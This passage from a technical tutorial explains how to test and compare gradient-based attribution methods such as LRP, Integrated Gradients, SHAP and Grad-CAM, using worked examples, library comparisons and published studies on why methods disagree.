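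The effect of each feature was measured by increasing its activation and recording the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". Two rank correlations between the scores and the effects were calculated across 116 features, one ignoring their signs (importance) and one including them (direction).

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
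| Nonlinear probe, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear probe, Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear probe, gradient times difference from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The three methods are identical for a linear probe. The correlations for importance were statistically significant in every row except the last, and none of the correlations for direction were significant. On the nonlinear probe, the methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between methods, so agreement between attribution methods can't replace measuring effects.

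The scores describe the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2, and a probe can rely on features that GPT-2 barely uses to predict its next word. The correlations could therefore be low even if the methods explained the probes well. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch to test whether the scores reveal what matters to the language model.

The result for direction has a simpler explanation, at least for the linear probe, where a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so this difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the baseline sentences, its score is −0.04, but another baseline sample with an average of 0.48 would make it +0.04. The weights themselves predicted direction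 fairly well, with a correlation of 0.41.

Scores for single sentences avoid this averaging. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed turned off active features one at a time and compared the effects with SHAP scores for the same sentence. The correlations for direction were still low, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the nonlinear one, so averaging explains only part of the problem.

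## How can a reimplemented gradient method be checked against the others?

Looking at a heatmap is a poor way to test gradient code, because a correct gradient map of a deep network often looks like noise, and a bug that drops negative signals can make it look cleaner. It is safer to compare numbers, first against the network's own outputs and only then against other methods, because a disagreement between two methods doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether either is.

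### Testing the gradient by itself

The gradient predicts how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, so the most direct test is to make that change. For input i,

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where h is a small step and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. In the running example at (2, 1), with h = 0.001, changing x₁ gives outputs of 3.003 and 2.997. Their difference divided by 0.002 is 3, which matches the gradient.

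This finite-difference test needs double precision. In single precision, which many networks use, neighboring numbers near 3 are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart. With a step of h = 10⁻⁶, a rounding error of that size changes the estimated slope by 0.12. In double precision, rounding changes the estimate by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The test can also fail for correct code if a ReLU switches on or off between the two points. At (0.5, 1), the slope for x₁ is −1 on one side and 3 on the other. The finite difference gives 1, while most libraries return −1 because they set a ReLU's slope at zero to 0. A smaller h or a different input usually fixes this.

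Testing every pixel of a 224 × 224 color photograph would take about 300,000 runs of the network. A cheaper test changes all the pixels at once along a random direction v and compares

[f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)] / 2h with Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the running example, both sides equal 6 when v = (1, −1). Testing a few random directions will reveal swapped axes or a missing factor. An error in only a few pixels can change the sum too little to notice, so it helps to test some individual pixels too.

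The next test is to run the code on a linear model, where the gradient must equal the weights at every input. For the investment forecast C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, the code must return (1.05, 10) for any amounts. This test catches indexing errors but not mistakes in handling ReLUs. The running example at (2, 1) also misses those mistakes, because both hidden neurons are active and code that ignored the ReLUs would still return the correct gradient, (3, −3). At (0, 1), h₁ is off and the correct gradient is (−1, −1), so such code would fail.

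### Using the known identities

Gradient times input equals basic-rule LRP in ReLU networks, as shown earlier. Without biases, it also equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, because the gradient is then the same everywhere on the line from zero to the input.

The table gives expected values for the running example and for the version with h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Quantity | No bias, (2, 1) | No bias, (0, 1) | With bias, (2, 1) |
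|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Input gradient | (3, −3) | (−1, −1) | (3, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (6, −3) | (0, −1) | (6, −3) |
| LRP, basic rule | (6, −3) | (0, −1) | (6, −3) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (6, −3) | (0, −1) | (6.67, −2.67) |
| Bias times its derivative | – | – | 1 |

In each column, the gradient-times-input scores and the bias term add up to the output. In a real ReLU network, one backward pass returns the derivatives for both the biases and the inputs, so this check takes almost no extra computation. The constants in batch normalization count as biases, and leaving them out is a likely reason for the total not matching the output. This check doesn't work for transformers, which can be checked with finite differences instead.

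A related test is to set every bias to zero in a copy of the network and check that the relevances of the inputs add up to the logit. Arras and colleagues suggest this as a sanity check for LRP code because the sum is exact only when the biases are zero. The copy may classify badly, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic being tested.

How close is close enough? One convenient measure is the largest absolute difference between two arrays, divided by the largest absolute value in the reference array. The following limits are rules of thumb:

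| Comparison | Largest acceptable relative difference |
|---|---|
| Gradient and finite differences, double precision | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two gradient implementations, single precision | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gradient times input and basic-rule LRP, single precision | 10⁻⁴ |

The last limit is looser because LRP code usually adds a small ε to its denominators, which can noticeably change the result when contributions nearly cancel. Integrated Gradients needs a separate tolerance for the error from using a finite number of steps.

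### Matching the settings

Two correct programs can return different arrays because they answer slightly different questions. Before comparing methods, confirm that both programs produce the same logits for the same input, then go through these settings:

| Setting | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Logit or probability | If a second class always has a logit of 0, the gradient of the first class's probability is about (0.14, −0.14) instead of (3, −3) |
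| Target class | One program explains the correct class and the other explains the class with the highest score |
| Evaluation mode | Dropout is still switching neurons off at random, or batch normalization is using the current batch |
| Signs | Absolute values turn (3, −3) into (3, 3) |
| Color channels | Derivatives of 3, −2 and −1 for one pixel become 0 if added, but 3 if the program keeps the largest absolute value |
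| Pixel scale | Dividing pixel values by 255 before the gradient is taken multiplies each derivative by 255 |
| Baseline | Zero means black in one encoding and medium gray in another |

iNNvestigate explains the output neuron with the largest activation unless the user supplies an index. In Alber and colleagues' VGG-16 example, the code removes the softmax, sums the color channels and divides the result by its largest absolute value. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps instead keep the largest absolute value across the channels, so the two pictures won't match even if the gradients are identical. Dividing by the largest value also removes any difference in scale, so the comparison should use the raw arrays.

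If two implementations give the same gradients but different products of gradient and input, the preprocessing is the first thing to check. It may have shifted the pixel values, as in the test by Kindermans and colleagues.

### Adding the same function to every logit

The choice between logits and probabilities has a deeper consequence. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding any function g(x) to all of them leaves every probability unchanged:

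exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Suppose the running example is the logit for "cat" and the logit for "dog" is always 0. At (2, 1) the logits are 3 and 0, so the probability of "cat" is 0.953. If we add 10x₂ to both, they become 13 and 10 and the probability is still 0.953. The gradient of the "cat" logit has changed from (3, −3) to (3, 7), so x₂ now appears to support the class.

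*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a modified VGG-19 network whose heatmaps were strongly distorted when computed from logits but unchanged when computed from probabilities.

This affects comparisons between networks, since two classifiers with identical probabilities can have quite different logit gradients. Two programs compared on the same network are unaffected because they use the same logits. One solution is to explain the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did for verb forms. In the example, the gradient of "cat" minus "dog" is (3, −3) before and after the change, because g cancels. Explaining probabilities also avoids the problem, but their gradients become very small when the network is confident.

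Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients of ordinary classifiers show recognizable objects because the logits also implicitly describe which images are typical of each class. Training that strengthened this property made the gradient maps more structured but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.01% to 72.20%. Weakening the property made the maps less structured. If this explanation is right, a clear gradient map may partly reflect what the network has learned about typical images, and not only how it tells the classes apart.

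### Choosing a reference library

For networks written in Keras, iNNvestigate is a convenient reference. It includes an analyzer, meant only for testing, that computes basic-rule LRP as gradient times input. Version 2.1.2, which the package index listed in September 2025, requires users to turn off eager execution, TensorFlow's default mode of running each operation immediately. It is therefore easiest to run iNNvestigate in a separate process and save its output arrays.

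For PyTorch, Captum covers a broad range of methods, while Zennit specializes in LRP. Lee and Millan Arias described Zennit in December 2025 as the most flexible and up-to-date LRP implementation. They also wrote that Captum and iNNvestigate make LRP hard to customize, but they cited Zennit's own developers for this claim.

LXT, the toolbox from AttnLRP's inventors, is the natural reference for checking AttnLRP on transformers. Lee and Millan Arias list support for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each model needs its own modified copy, which may no longer match the original if the original model code changes. Results from any of these libraries should include the library's version number.

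Even reference libraries disagree in places. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares the R package innsight with five Python packages, including Captum, Zennit and iNNvestigate, on 1,600 small untrained networks. It treats average absolute differences of up to 10⁻⁶ as rounding error. Gradients and gradient times input mostly agreed across packages. The larger differences had identifiable causes:

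- **Integrated Gradients.** The deeplift package evaluates the gradient at the middle of each step, while Zennit and innsight use the end. Captum lets the user choose.
- **Biases in the alpha-beta rule.** For one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, the output is 0.75. With α = 1 and β = 0, innsight gives the input a relevance of 0.75 and iNNvestigate 2.0.2 gives it 1, probably because iNNvestigate counts the negative bias among the positive contributions.
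- **Pooling.** The shap package treats max-pooling differently from Captum and innsight when it computes DeepSHAP. For average pooling, Captum and iNNvestigate always use the basic LRP rule.
- **Saturated tanh neurons.** Very small denominators produced differences of up to 10⁻³ in DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

In the running example with a bias, Integrated Gradients with 20 steps gives (6.6, −2.7) if it evaluates the gradient at the end of each step and (6.7, −2.65) if it evaluates it in the middle. Both results approach (6.67, −2.67) as the number of steps grows, so a difference that shrinks with more steps is an approximation error. A difference that stays the same needs another explanation.

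### Two controls

A correlation of 0.7 between two heatmaps means little without a baseline. iNNvestigate includes two analyzers that can provide one. "Random" returns Gaussian noise, which shows what the similarity measure gives for unrelated maps. "Input" returns the image itself, which shows how much similarity comes from the picture alone.

Suppose an image has four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 1), and two methods return absolute scores of (0, 0, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 5, 2). The methods rank the last two pixels in opposite order, but their scores have a correlation of 0.74 because both are zero on the background. The image itself, used as the "input" control, has correlations of 0.98 and 0.86 with the two maps. Any method that multiplies by the input will give the background zero scores, so agreement between methods is informative only if it clearly exceeds agreement with this control.

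The controls test the comparison, not the gradient code, and they can't replace the randomization tests described earlier.

### Reading a difference that remains

If two methods should give identical results but don't, comparing their intermediate arrays layer by layer, starting from the output, shows where they first diverge, which is where the cause lies. iNNvestigate can store these arrays and check them for infinite or undefined values. A constant ratio between the final scores usually points to the starting value or the pixel scale. If the difference disappears when all biases are set to zero, that suggests the methods treat biases differently.

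Other differences between methods are expected. In the running example, the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives (3.90, −0.90), while gradient times input gives (6, −3). If gradient code reproduced the gamma-rule scores, that would be evidence of a bug.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* shows how much correct methods can differ. It uses the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection with three equations and chaotic solutions. The researchers trained a ReLU network to predict the system's state a short time ahead, and it reached an R² of 0.9999 on test data. Because the equations are known, they could calculate the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present one. They used these to build three references: the derivatives themselves, the derivatives multiplied by the state, and the derivatives averaged along a path from a baseline.

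Across 500 states, the methods fell into three groups that matched the references. The input gradient was close to the true derivatives, gradient times input and LRP formed a second group, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values formed a third. With signs included, the correlation between the input gradient and the gradient-times-input group was between −0.08 and 0.02. This is probably because many of the standardized inputs were negative, and multiplying by a negative value reverses the sign of the gradient. A correct gradient can therefore be almost uncorrelated with a correct contribution score.

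The grouping is partly a result of the setup, since each reference uses the same formula as one of the methods it is compared with. Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with the gamma-rule version of LRP and 0.68 with the α = 1, β = 0 version. Both versions used their special rule in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the others, so the 0.95 correlation doesn't show that using the gamma rule in every layer would give similar scores.

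The study also found that the network's attributions matched the physical references least well in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly in those regions, so many wrong sensitivities can still produce a good forecast. A gradient that looks physically wrong may therefore be correct for a network that has learned the wrong relationship. Comparing the gradient with finite differences on the network can distinguish this from a bug.

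Practitioners often see attribution methods differ and have no way to interpret the differences. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said that methods disagree when their top features, the order of those features or their signs differ. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods can't be compared directly. In 86% of responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, people either resolved disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

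Krishna and colleagues measure "feature agreement" as the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. If two methods select features {1, 2} and {1, 3}, their agreement for k = 2 is 0.5. Feature agreement doesn't distinguish errors from differences in what the methods measure. In the investment forecast, the gradient and gradient times input rank different investments first, so their feature agreement for k = 1 is zero, although both are correct.

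*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control during training how much attribution methods disagree about a model. That could make explanations less confusing, but agreement between methods would still be weak evidence that either is right.

### Expected agreement, method by method

The table assumes the same network, input, target logit and preprocessing.

| Method | What it should match | Conditions | If the conditions fail |
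|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient from a library | Your gradient | Always | Look for a bug or a mismatched setting |
| SmoothGrad | Your gradient, approximately | The noise is too small to switch neurons on or off | Expect a smoother map |
| Guided backpropagation | Your gradient | The network has no ReLUs, or no negative signals reach active ones | Expect a different map |
| LRP, basic rule | Gradient times input | ReLU network, biases in the denominators, max-pooling sends relevance only to the largest value | Expect differences from biases, pooling or activation functions |
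| LRP, epsilon rule | Gradient times input, approximately | As for the basic rule, with a very small ε | Expect smaller scores where contributions nearly cancel |
| LRP, gamma, alpha-beta or z-B rule | Another implementation of the same rule | Same parameters and treatment of biases | No match with gradient times input expected |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient times input | ReLU network without biases, zero baseline | Check that the scores add up to the change from the baseline |
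| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Gradient times input | ReLU network without biases, zero baseline | Check the same total |
| Shapley values | Gradient times input | Linear model, zero baseline | Check the same total |
| AttnLRP or CP-LRP | Gradient times input on the model with rewritten operations | Same rules for attention, normalization and activation functions | No match with the ordinary gradient expected |
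| Grad-CAM | Another Grad-CAM implementation | Same layer and method of enlargement | No pixel-by-pixel match with the gradient expected |
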